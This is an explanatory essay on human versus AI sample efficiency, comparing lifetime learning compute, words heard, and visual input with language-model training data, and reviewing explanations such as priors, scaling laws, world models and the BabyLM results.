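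Business success tends to come later. In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones and colleagues used US government records to show that founders averaged about 42 when they started their companies, and that founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand averaged 45. Founders who had already worked in the same industry were much more likely to succeed. But 45-year-olds also tend to have more savings and contacts than 25-year-olds, so their success may not be due only to what they have learned.

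### What these ages do to the lifetime anchor

The table converts the ages into computation at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, before any efficiency allowance.

| Work | Age used | Computation by that age (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Great science and invention, 1900 | 30 | 9 × 10²³ |
| Professional chess | 35 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Great science and invention, 2000 | 40 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Founding a very fast-growing company | 45 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
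| Nobel-winning physics after 1985 | 50 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

Replacing Cotra's 32 years with 50 would delay her forecast by only about six and a half months. But the change between 1900 and 2000 is a problem for the idea behind the anchor. Human brains needed a third more computation to do great science because people had more to learn, and because universities and funders changed how long scientists spent preparing, not because brains had changed. The length of learning therefore depends partly on the society and the period.

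#### One person's learning and a society's

A physicist can learn quantum mechanics in a few years because other people spent decades working it out and then wrote textbooks. The lifetime anchor includes the computation in the physicist's brain but not in the brains of the people who produced the textbooks. If a million researchers had each lived to 40, their brains would together have performed about 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

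Chess has a similar history on a smaller scale. Lappo (2023) used 3.45 million games played between 1971 and 2019 to study openings, the first moves of a game, as a form of cultural evolution. A player who learns a standard opening benefits from thousands of games that other people played.

An AI developer can use the same written record, so a model does not have to rediscover quantum mechanics. It is therefore reasonable to leave the earlier researchers' computation out of the estimate of training compute. But the anchor then estimates, at best, the compute needed to learn what a scientist already knows. Adding to that knowledge takes further work, and probably many copies of the model running at once. It may also require skills that nobody has written down, such as how to make a finicky experiment work.

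#### Training once and copying the result

Every scientist has to learn this knowledge from scratch. Jones estimated that later career starts alone reduced an innovator's lifetime potential by 30% over the twentieth century. By contrast, each copy of a trained model starts with everything the original learned.

A model could avoid much of the learning that members of a human team repeat. Suppose five specialists each learn for 31 years, of which 25 cover the same language, schooling and basic science. Together they spend 155 years learning. A model that learned the shared material once and then each specialty in turn would need the equivalent of 55 years. Developers could also train an existing model on new discoveries instead of starting again, if they prevent it from forgetting older material. But a developer who changes a model's basic design may have to repeat much of the training.

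Copying also changes how much training is worthwhile. In Jones's model, people choose the length of their education to get the most research out of a lifetime. The best time to stop satisfies

f′(E) × ∫ g(a) da = f(E) × g(E)

where E is the age at which education ends, f(E) is how much that education contributes to research, and g(a) is the person's ability at age a for other reasons, such as health. The integral runs from E to the end of life. The left side is the benefit of a little more education over the remaining career, and the right side is the research the person gives up to get it.

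A person stops studying when the research they would give up outweighs the benefit of more education, even if studying longer would still make them a better researcher. A developer pays for extra training once, gets the benefit in every copy, and can keep using an earlier version in the meantime. It could therefore make sense to train a model well past the point at which a scientist would start work.

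A thousand copies of an AI are not equivalent to a thousand scientists, though. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, a highly cited paper requires luck in the choice of project. Scientists with different backgrounds try different things, but copies with the same training may keep choosing similar projects unless their developers give them different instructions or train them on different material.

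## How much a person sees, hears and reads by adulthood

One of Cotra's reasons for the efficiency allowance was that GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes of nonstop reading. But nobody reads nonstop, and children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. By adulthood, a person has encountered roughly a hundred thousand times fewer words than a recent language model trains on. But if a forecaster counts everything the light-sensitive cells of one eye could signal, the person has taken in thousands of times more data than the model.

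### Words heard and read

The best evidence about speech comes from small recorders that young children carried in their clothes. Researchers in the Denver area recruited 329 English-speaking families and collected 3,213 12-hour recordings of children aged two months to four years. Software estimated how many words adults had spoken near the child. People transcribed 70 hours of recordings to check the software and found that its count was 2% too low on average.

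The children heard about 12,700 adult words a day, and after the first few months that number hardly changed with age. At the same rate, a child would hear 19 million words by the age of four and 83 million by 18. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the recordings, which stopped at four. Both figures leave out reading, television, other children's speech and anything said outside the 12 hours.

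The number of words children hear also varies greatly between families. Children whose mothers had a college degree heard about 14,800 words a day, compared with 11,400 for those whose mothers had not finished high school. By age four, children of the most talkative 2% of parents had heard about 30 million more words than children of the least talkative 2%, a difference larger than the total the average child hears in that time.

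*The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The Denver recordings averaged 1,060 words an hour. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* cites averages of 972 to 2,729 from other studies that recorded children at home. Patel's figure is rather high for speech alone but looks reasonable once reading is included. The Denver rate over 16 waking hours a day gives 111 million words by age 18, and reading two books a week for ten years would add about 100 million.

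The BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, uses 100 million words as a round figure for what a child has encountered by about age 13. That is 21,000 words a day, two-thirds more than the Denver children heard from adults.

Michael Frank, the psychologist who criticised the grammar study, gives a wider range in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). He estimates that a person hears and reads between 30 million and 400 million words by age 20. The upper figure is for someone who hears a lot of speech and reads two or three books a week for years. The lower figure is for someone who hears about 100,000 words a month while growing up and never reads. Frank noted that even a child who hears much less than others can learn the rules of a new board game at school, so the lower figure may be closer to what a person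 needs.

### Trillions of tokens

Open models, whose parameters are published, now train on far more text than GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion, Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Companies with closed models often keep the figure secret. Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

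At three quarters of a word per token, 200 million words are about 270 million tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has therefore had 56,000 times as much language as a person, and one trained on 40 trillion has had 150,000 times as much. With Frank's range for people, the ratio could be anywhere from 28,000 to a million. Patel's ratio, "close to a million fold", requires a training set of around 200 trillion tokens, several times larger than any of these open models used.

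The same calculation for GPT-3 gives a ratio of about 1,100. The ratio grew more than a hundredfold in about five years because developers collected more text. It measures how much text they chose to use, which may be far more than a model needs to reach a particular level of ability.

Cotra's figure of 100 lifetimes also changes if a lifetime is measured in the words a person encounters. At 2,000 words an hour, a person encounters about 370 million words by age 32. By that measure, GPT-3 trained on about 600 lifetimes of words and Llama 4 Scout on about 80,000.

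### LeCun's petabyte and its correction

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that text is a small part of what a child learns from. In the interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he took a language model's training data to be 10¹³ tokens, or about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He then estimated that a four-year-old has received about fifty times as many bytes through the eyes. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, gives the steps:

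16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The fibres are those of the optic nerves, which carry signals from the eyes to the brain, and 10¹⁵ bytes is a petabyte.

The critic who disagreed with Byrnes in 2026 also corrected this calculation. An optic nerve fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of the 10 bytes LeCun assumed. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the critic counted the second eye as adding only a fifth as much information as the first. Together these corrections cut LeCun's total by a factor of 13, to about 86 terabytes by age four. By age 12 a child would have received about 300 terabytes.

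LeCun's own figure has come down by about as much. In 2026 he put a four-year-old's visual input at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He gave about the same figure for all the text on the internet, so the child no longer had a fiftyfold lead.

The rate of 10 bits a second per cell comes from guinea pigs, and other measurements differ. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports averages of 21 and 13 bits a second for two groups of guinea-pig cells, and only about 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots. At 10 bits a second per fibre, a human optic nerve with a million fibres would carry 10 million bits a second. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, a high-quality YouTube stream runs at about 8 million.

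The text side of the comparison also needs a correction. LeCun counted two bytes, or 16 bits, per token, which is the space needed to store one. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, and a token averages about four characters. Forty trillion tokens therefore take up 80 terabytes but hold only about 20 terabytes of information. A 12-year-old's 300 terabytes is about four times the storage size and 15 times the information content. The second comparison is fairer because the optic nerve estimate is also a measure of information.

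### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, compared what the senses take in with what people do. They calculated that each cone, a cell that detects colour and detail, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. The retina compresses this to at most about 100 million bits a second in the optic nerve, and even that rate requires unusually strong stimulation.

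Behaviour is far slower than sensing. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which is 10 bits a second at one bit per character. Memory champions take in information at a similar rate, so finger speed is not the main limit. A record holder in "speed cards" memorised a shuffled pack after looking at it for 12.74 seconds. A pack of 52 cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion took in about 226 bits, or 18 a second. Rates across a dozen activities ranged from about 5 to 50 bits a second, with reading at 28 to 45. Zheng and Meister rounded the rates to 10⁹ bits a second sensed and 10 used, a ratio of 100 million.

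"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" concludes that a person who absorbed 10 bits a second day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. If that rate is right, words make up a large share of what people learn from, because Patel's 2,000 words an hour carry about 3 bits a second, nearly a third of it. By LeCun's count, however, words are a negligible part of a child's input.

But the rate of 10 bits a second is a narrow measure. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) defines it as the uncertainty a person can remove each second about the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder does not. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, but told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people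 use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate".

Zheng and Meister considered unconscious learning. When researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, the kittens' visual cortex reorganised to suit the stripes. The kittens saw the stripes at orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and describing that change takes only log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister inferred that the visual system learns very little from the general statistics of what an animal sees.

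This calculation measures what the kitten ended up knowing, which can be much less than what it had to see. Someone who tosses a coin a thousand times to find out that it lands heads 70% of the time receives nearly a thousand bits but needs only about seven to write down the answer. Similarly, the 4 gigabytes are an estimate of what a person could retain, while a training corpus is what a model receives. Comparing the 4 gigabytes with the size of a trained model would be more consistent. Patel puts the largest models at terabytes, so the human figure would still be smaller, but by a factor of perhaps a thousand instead of tens of thousands.

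### One childhood, counted six ways

The table applies each rate to the first 18 years of life at 16 waking hours a day, which is 380 million seconds. The last column compares each total with 40 trillion tokens at 4 bits each, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

| What is counted | Bits per second | Total by 18 (bits) | Compared with the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read, at 2,000 an hour | 3 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 140,000 times less |
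| Information used in behaviour | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁹ | 42,000 times less |
| Visual signals reaching the cortex | 10⁴ | 3.8 × 10¹² | 42 times less |
| Optic nerves, corrected rate | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 28 times more |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's 2024 rate | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 380 times more |
| Cones of one eye, at full capacity | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3,800 times more |

The person has used more data than the model if we count at the optic nerve, but less at the visual cortex. The cortex figure comes from the review *The restless brain*, which reports that 10¹⁰ bits a second reach the retina, 10⁶ leave it and 10⁴ arrive at the cortex's input layer. The last number may be too low. Zheng and Meister describe the first visual area as 10,000 modules of about 100,000 neurons each, working in parallel, so 10⁴ bits a second would be only one bit a second for each module. If the true figure were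 a hundred times higher, the person would have used slightly more data than the model at the cortex too.

The lifetime anchor doesn't include data, so these counts don't change its estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP. They matter for the efficiency allowance, because the evidence that AI models learn less efficiently than people is strong if a forecaster counts words but almost absent if they count signals in the optic nerve.

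### People who cannot see or hear

LeCun counts only visual input, so a person born blind receives none of his total. Patel points out that blind people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, though they may lack skills that depend on sight. Byrnes made the same argument in reply to the 2026 correction and extended it to deafblind people. Blind children do not fall far behind, as they would if a child's intelligence depended on hundreds of terabytes of visual input.

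This is good evidence that a child can do without vision, but weaker evidence about sensory experience in general, because a blind child still hears, touches things and moves around. How much input remains is hard to say. *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*, a rough tally posted online, gives 153 petabytes of vision by the age of 30, 4.7 of touch and 0.17 of hearing. On those figures, a deafblind person would receive about 3% of the total. But the tally counts vision at the light-sensitive cells, before the retina compresses it, and counts every touch receptor as sending 8 bits a second all the time. At the corrected rate for the optic nerves, vision supplies only 1.5 megabytes a second, less than the 5 megabytes a second that the tally gives for touch.

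Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind person, learned language from words spelled into her hand and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. But she could see and hear until she was 19 months old, so her case does not settle the matter. By that age, at the corrected rate and with 11 waking hours a day, her eyes had taken in about 34 terabytes, more than the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. People deafblind from birth would be a better test, but they are few, and the conditions that cause deafblindness often affect the brain as well.

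Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words but are no less intelligent. This argument is less convincing because a deaf child in a signing family sees signed sentences all day, and Patel gives no count of them.

The evidence from blind people undermines the claim that children need more data than AI models do. But counting only words is not the right comparison either, because a child who hears the word "dog" has usually seen, heard or touched one, while a model trained only on text has to learn what dogs are like from other words.

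### Repetition in what people see

Much of what reaches the eye is repetitive. A child sees the same kitchen thousands of times, and most of it looks the same from one second to the next. The retina removes some of this repetition before the signal enters the optic nerve, but it cannot remove what recurs over hours or years, so the corrected figure of 300 terabytes still overstates how much of a child's visual experience is new.

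According to Le's notes, LeCun answers that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a system predicts hidden parts of its data from the rest, as a language model predicts the next token, and this works only if the parts are related. Random static on a television screen contains a huge number of bits, but a viewer learns nothing from it. LeCun is right about this, but it also weakens his comparison, because data with more bits need not contain more to learn.

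Lex Fridman raised a related objection when he interviewed LeCun on his podcast. Language is already compressed, he said, so a byte of text may hold more knowledge than a byte of video. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate description of what people know, and that most knowledge comes from interacting with the physical world.

Comparing hours of video avoids the problem of weighing pictures against words. V-JEPA 2, a model Meta released in 2025 to test LeCun's approach, trained on more than a million hours of video, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. That is at least 60 times the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake, and nearly ten times the total of about 105,000 for an 18-year-old. The clips are probably more varied than one child's surroundings, though the child can also choose where to look and what to pick up. Many language models now train on images as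 well, and Byrnes argued that any comparison with sighted people should include those data.

The remaining difficulty is converting what people sense into tokens. Patel put a person's whole sensory input by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, or about 25 to 2,500 for each waking second. That total is well below what a recent language model trains on. But at 4 bits a token, the corrected rate for the optic nerves is 3 million tokens a second, more than a thousand times Patel's highest figure. To choose between these estimates, we would need to know how much of the signal in the optic nerve a child's brain learns from, and nobody has measured that.

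## Why people need fewer examples than AI models

A recent language model trains on roughly a hundred thousand times more words than a person has heard and read by adulthood. There is a similar gap in driving. Some teenagers learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. By comparison, according to the critic who answered Byrnes in 2026, Waymo's cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its self-driving software on.

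The gap remains even if we count the 16 years a teenager has spent learning how the world works. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's cars have been on the road for about 70 times as long, and Tesla's for about 3,600 times. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude even with the 16 years included. Tesla's figure is within that range, and Waymo's is below it. Mileage probably overstates how much data these systems need, since most miles are uneventful, but Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

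Researchers call a learner sample-efficient if it needs little data. The main explanations for people's sample efficiency are that they know more before they start, that evolution gave them useful goals, that their brains are larger than AI models, and that they learn from imagined experience. Some of these advantages would make AI cheaper to train if engineers could copy them, and others would make it more expensive.

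### What people know before they start

Someone who sees a ladder in an unfamiliar video game assumes it is for climbing. Assumptions that a learner brings to a task are called priors. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much priors help. They built a game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door, then changed the pictures or controls to remove one kind of clue at a time, without changing the shortest route. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version without being told the goal.

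| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Objects look like something misleading, such as a coin for an enemy | 6.1 |
| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
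| Plain decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 |
| All the visual clues about objects are missing | 20 |

Without any of the visual clues, players moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original. Many gave up, even though the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the people who gave up were the slowest, the true average time is longer than 20 minutes.

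To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues made similar changes to a smaller game and trained an AI agent on it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or which surfaces were solid made no significant difference to the agent. Making similar things look different roughly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers think this is because the agent used a convolutional network, a design that gave it a prior of its own by treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

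The experiment is good evidence that priors make people faster, but it leaves much of the gap unexplained. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with altered ones, while the agent needed about 4 million either way. Even without the clues from ordinary pictures, then, people needed about 600 times fewer actions than the agent. In the larger game, removing the clues slowed people by a factor of 11, but that game was too hard for the agents of the time.

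Some of the remaining gap must come from prior knowledge that the experiment did not remove. The players still knew that games have goals, that things fall and that arrow keys move a character. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they had great trouble finishing the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Nobody has measured how much of the factor of 600 this remaining knowledge would account for.

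Priors can also mislead people. In another simple game, 30 people went straight to a princess, assuming she was the goal, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Byrnes accepts that a teenager's life experience makes the driving comparison unfair, but he asks why nobody has given an AI system the same advantage. A developer could let a general learning algorithm explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read books for the equivalent of 18 years, then give it 30 hours in a car. He argues that if any existing algorithm could learn to drive that way, somebody would have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

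### What evolution could have passed on

Some priors may be innate. Dubey and colleagues cite research showing that two-month-old babies already expect an object to move as a connected whole. They also point out that babies seem to acquire these priors roughly in order of how much each one helped adults in the game. But babies can learn things in two months, so an early prior is not necessarily innate.

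The genome is far too small for evolution to have passed on a trained network. It holds about 750 megabytes, and storing even one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take more than 100,000 times as much.

But a short instruction can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. A programmer can specify a convolutional network in a few lines of code, and Dubey and colleagues' agent needed twice as many actions when its built-in assumption failed. So although the genome is too small to encode a finished network, it could still give people a strong head start.

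Patel thinks evolution mostly supplied good settings for the learning process and good goals. Adam Marblestone develops the idea about goals in an Asterisk article on Byrnes's theory of the brain. In this theory, the cortex and several other regions start with very little knowledge and learn throughout life. The hypothalamus and brainstem are mostly hardwired and produce the rewards and other signals that train the rest. Survival and reproduction come too late to serve as feedback, so evolution added earlier rewards for things such as play, exploration and company. An inborn fear of things rushing towards them could similarly help learner drivers by warning them well before a crash.

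Marblestone points out that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put its detailed instructions there. Marblestone also cites young songbirds, which practise a song they have heard from an older bird. Some of their dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to the original or strays further from it, so the bird gets feedback on each note without a teacher. Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details. These findings show that the brain has specialised training signals, but not how much those signals reduce the experience an animal needs to learn.

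AI researchers have had some success with similar signals. Agent57, which received extra rewards for finding anything new, beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games. Earlier agents had failed at some of those games because they hardly ever reached a reward. Agent57 shows that the right reward can make a hard game learnable, but not that it makes the game quick to learn. According to the critic, Byrnes himself thinks the learning algorithm explains more of the gap than the rewards do.

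Patel also objects that evolution cannot explain why models still need so much data after their initial training. To teach a model one kind of professional work, companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and the model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person can learn a new programming language with far less teaching.

### How much data a larger model would save

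The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses. The critic compares this with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which would make the brain 15 times larger if a synapse counts as one parameter. Larger models learn more from each example, so the brain's size might partly explain why people need fewer examples.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured the effect of size in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. They trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

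L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. The estimated exponents were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

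Suppose a developer has divided a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data in the best possible way. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. That change would shrink the parameter term by a% and increase the data term by b%. At the best division the two effects cancel, which means

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The parameter term is therefore b/a, or 0.82, times the data term, and the two together are 1.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term. Its data term could grow to 1.82 times the original size before its loss was as high as the smaller model's. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the number of tokens could fall by a factor of

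(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula with both exponents equal to 0.353, which gives a saving of about 7.

Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve from today's models. Even making a model infinitely large would reduce the data needed by less than a factor of ten, and he estimates that people are between thousands and millions of times more sample-efficient. For size alone to reduce the data needed by a factor of 50,000, with b unchanged, the exponent a would have to be about 0.014 instead of 0.34. A model only 15 times larger would need about 4.2 times fewer tokens.

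Developers often train a model on more text than is optimal for its size, because small models are cheaper to run. Making such a model larger would reduce the text it needs by more than it would for an optimally trained model. If the model has trained on ten times the optimal amount, the formula gives a maximum reduction of about 29 times, which is still far too small to explain why people need so few examples.

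#### Where the formula runs out

Patel's argument applies the formula far outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. Their models had between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The brain has nearly 10,000 times as many synapses as their largest model had parameters, and a person encounters about 270 million tokens by adulthood, a twentieth of the smallest amount of data they used.

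Patel's conclusion is also partly built into the formula, which adds the parameter and data terms, so no increase in size can reduce the loss that comes from having too little data. This worked well for the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained, but it may not hold for a model that is ten thousand times larger or learns differently. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern proposes training enormous models on small, varied datasets, changing the parameters in unusually large steps. He suggests that they would do badly for most of the training and then begin to generalise as people do. He calls this speculative, and testing it would take a model with trillions of parameters.

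Patel's argument is therefore strong evidence that making current models larger won't be enough to match people, but much weaker evidence about other ways of training a large model.

#### The computer in the car

Model size may matter more for driving, because the software has to run on a computer inside the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. The brain has over 4,000 times as many synapses. If driving follows a formula like Hoffmann and colleagues', a model of fixed size can never reduce its loss below E + A/N^a, however many miles it trains on. The critic thinks this is probably the main reason self-driving cars need so much data, and that truly solving the problem might take a larger onboard computer.

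The comparison with the whole brain exaggerates the difference, because people use their brains for many things besides driving. Also, nobody has shown that driving follows the same formula as text.

The critic guessed more specifically, in a reply to Byrnes and with 60% confidence, that a system with over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of nonstop driving is nearly 900 times a teenager's 20 hours, although the system would not have had a childhood of learning beforehand.

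### Learning from imagined experience

A driver waiting at a junction can imagine pulling out and decide against it. Some AI systems do something similar by learning a world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action. They can then plan or practise using those predictions instead of real experience.

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) tests this on 26 Atari games, giving the system the equivalent of two hours of play in each. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score, the system's median was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. It beat the human score in 15 games. The mean is so high partly because the system did extremely well in a few games, such as Breakout, where it scored 400 points to the human's 30.

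Its failures were just as extreme. In Private Eye, where the player has to search a large area for clues, it scored 100 points and the human scored 69,571. In Freeway, where the player has to get a chicken across a busy road, it scored zero. People already know what a road is and why a chicken would need to avoid the cars, but the system has to find out by trial and error, and it gets no reward until the chicken reaches the other side.

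Even so, an earlier system called DQN needed 500 times as much data as the first version of EfficientZero to reach a similar level on these games, according to the paper that introduced EfficientZero, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). World models and better algorithms can therefore save far more data than increasing model size can under the formula for language models, at least in simple games.

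#### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a harder test. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, make better tools and then dig, in a world that is different every time. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first AI system to find diamonds without learning from human play or from tasks arranged in order of difficulty. DreamerV3 found them within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at the game's 20 steps a second.

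Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained its successor, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The system learned to predict how the picture would change after each action, then improved by trial and error inside its own predictions, without ever practising in the real game. When tested on a thousand one-hour games, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An earlier OpenAI system, trained on about 100 times as much video, rarely got further than making sticks.

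Dreamer 4 learned to predict the effects of actions nearly as well when Hafner and colleagues gave it the mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video. This is encouraging for robots and self-driving cars, because video is far more plentiful than recordings of people's exact movements. But Dreamer 4's world model remembers only 9.6 seconds, and it sometimes changes the objects in a player's inventory for no reason. Dreamer 4 also finds a diamond in only 0.7% of attempts, far less often than a person who can find one in 20 minutes.

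#### Whether imagined experience counts as data

Byrnes objects that these systems are less sample-efficient than they look. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and other board games, which played 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the other 39,999,900, Byrnes would find that interesting, but would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

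Byrnes also thinks that imagination gives people less extra experience than it gives AI systems. Someone replaying a chess game in their head mostly ignores everything else, so the imagined game replaces real experience. A reader suggested that people might run many quick simulations unconsciously, but Byrnes did not find this plausible.

A lack of world models cannot fully explain why people learn to drive from less data than AI models do. The critic points out that Waymo and Tesla already train their software inside world models and still use far more data than a teenager does.

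### Training on a child's worth of words

The BabyLM challenge tests how well models learn language from limited text, with at most 100 million words allowed in its main track. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) reported on 32 models in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. Some did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on a grammar test that checks whether a model prefers "the cats sleep" to "the cats sleeps", and similar pairs. All of them fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks, and they were well behind children at noticing when someone's contribution to a conversation is unhelpful or irrelevant.

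None of the new models in the main track scored higher overall than a method that had won the year before. Many teams used a curriculum, giving the model easy text before hard text, but the best results came from changes to the model's design or its training task.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 covering English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that by September the best grammar scores were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. The English score came from the 100-million-word track, while the Dutch and Chinese scores came from training on 50 million words. Knowledge of the world remains much harder. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest score in the 100-million-word track on a test of common sense and other basic knowledge,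 just 59.54%, where guessing would get about 50%. A model trained on about as many words as a child hears seems to learn most of the grammar, but very little about what the words describe.

Frank suggested that people may need fewer examples partly because children can see what people are talking about, and partly because they learn more from words when adults respond to them. BabyLM has tracks that could test both ideas, but neither pictures nor feedback has helped models much so far. The only new model trained on pictures as well as text in 2025 did worse than the organisers' baseline models. Models that learned from a larger model's feedback generally scored below those trained only on text. These results are weak evidence against Frank's suggestions, because Charpentier and colleagues think the rules of the picture track may have held entrants back, and because a model's marks on stories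 are a poor substitute for a parent's responses.

Frank also warned that researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give language models difficult ones, so part of the gap may come from the tests. The tests could not explain all of the gap, because human adults pass most of the tests that researchers give to language models, despite having heard or read far fewer words than the models were trained on.

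### Learning within a prompt

A trained language model can also learn from its prompt, the text it is given, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. For example, if a programmer includes instructions for an unfamiliar tool in the prompt, the model can often use the tool correctly straight away. The critic and Gwern both consider in-context learning a fairer comparison with an adult's quick learning, because the model, like the adult, has already learned a great deal.

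For a single task, it is fair to compare a model that reads instructions in its prompt with a good programmer who reads the same instructions. The programmer also relies on years of earlier learning, and both may need only one example. This partly answers Patel's complaint about the data that models need for each new skill, since his examples involve changing the model's parameters. But companies pay hundreds of experts to write training data, which suggests that a few pages of instructions don't work as well.

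The comparison is much less fair for skills that take longer to learn. A person who has learned to drive can still drive the next day, but a model loses what it learned from a prompt when the prompt is gone, unless some other system stores it. Twenty hours of driving would also make a very long prompt, between 1.8 million and 180 million tokens at the 25 to 2,500 tokens a second implied by Patel's estimate of what people sense.

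Models also need a lot of training data before they can learn in context. Charpentier and colleagues found that the BabyLM models could not do so reliably. They cite research showing that the mechanisms behind in-context learning develop only after a model has trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the number in 100 million words. Children can learn the rules of a new game long before they have heard or read that much language. In-context learning therefore shows that a trained model can learn quickly, but doesn't explain why the model needs so much text first.

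### Whether fewer examples would mean less computation

For the lifetime anchor, the number of examples matters only through its effect on compute:

training FLOP = number of examples × FLOP per example

If a new method needs a thousand times fewer examples but a thousand times more computation for each, training takes the same total computation. The critic thinks most ways of reducing the data needed will leave that total unchanged or even raise it. Byrnes thinks a better learning algorithm could reduce both the data and the computation needed.

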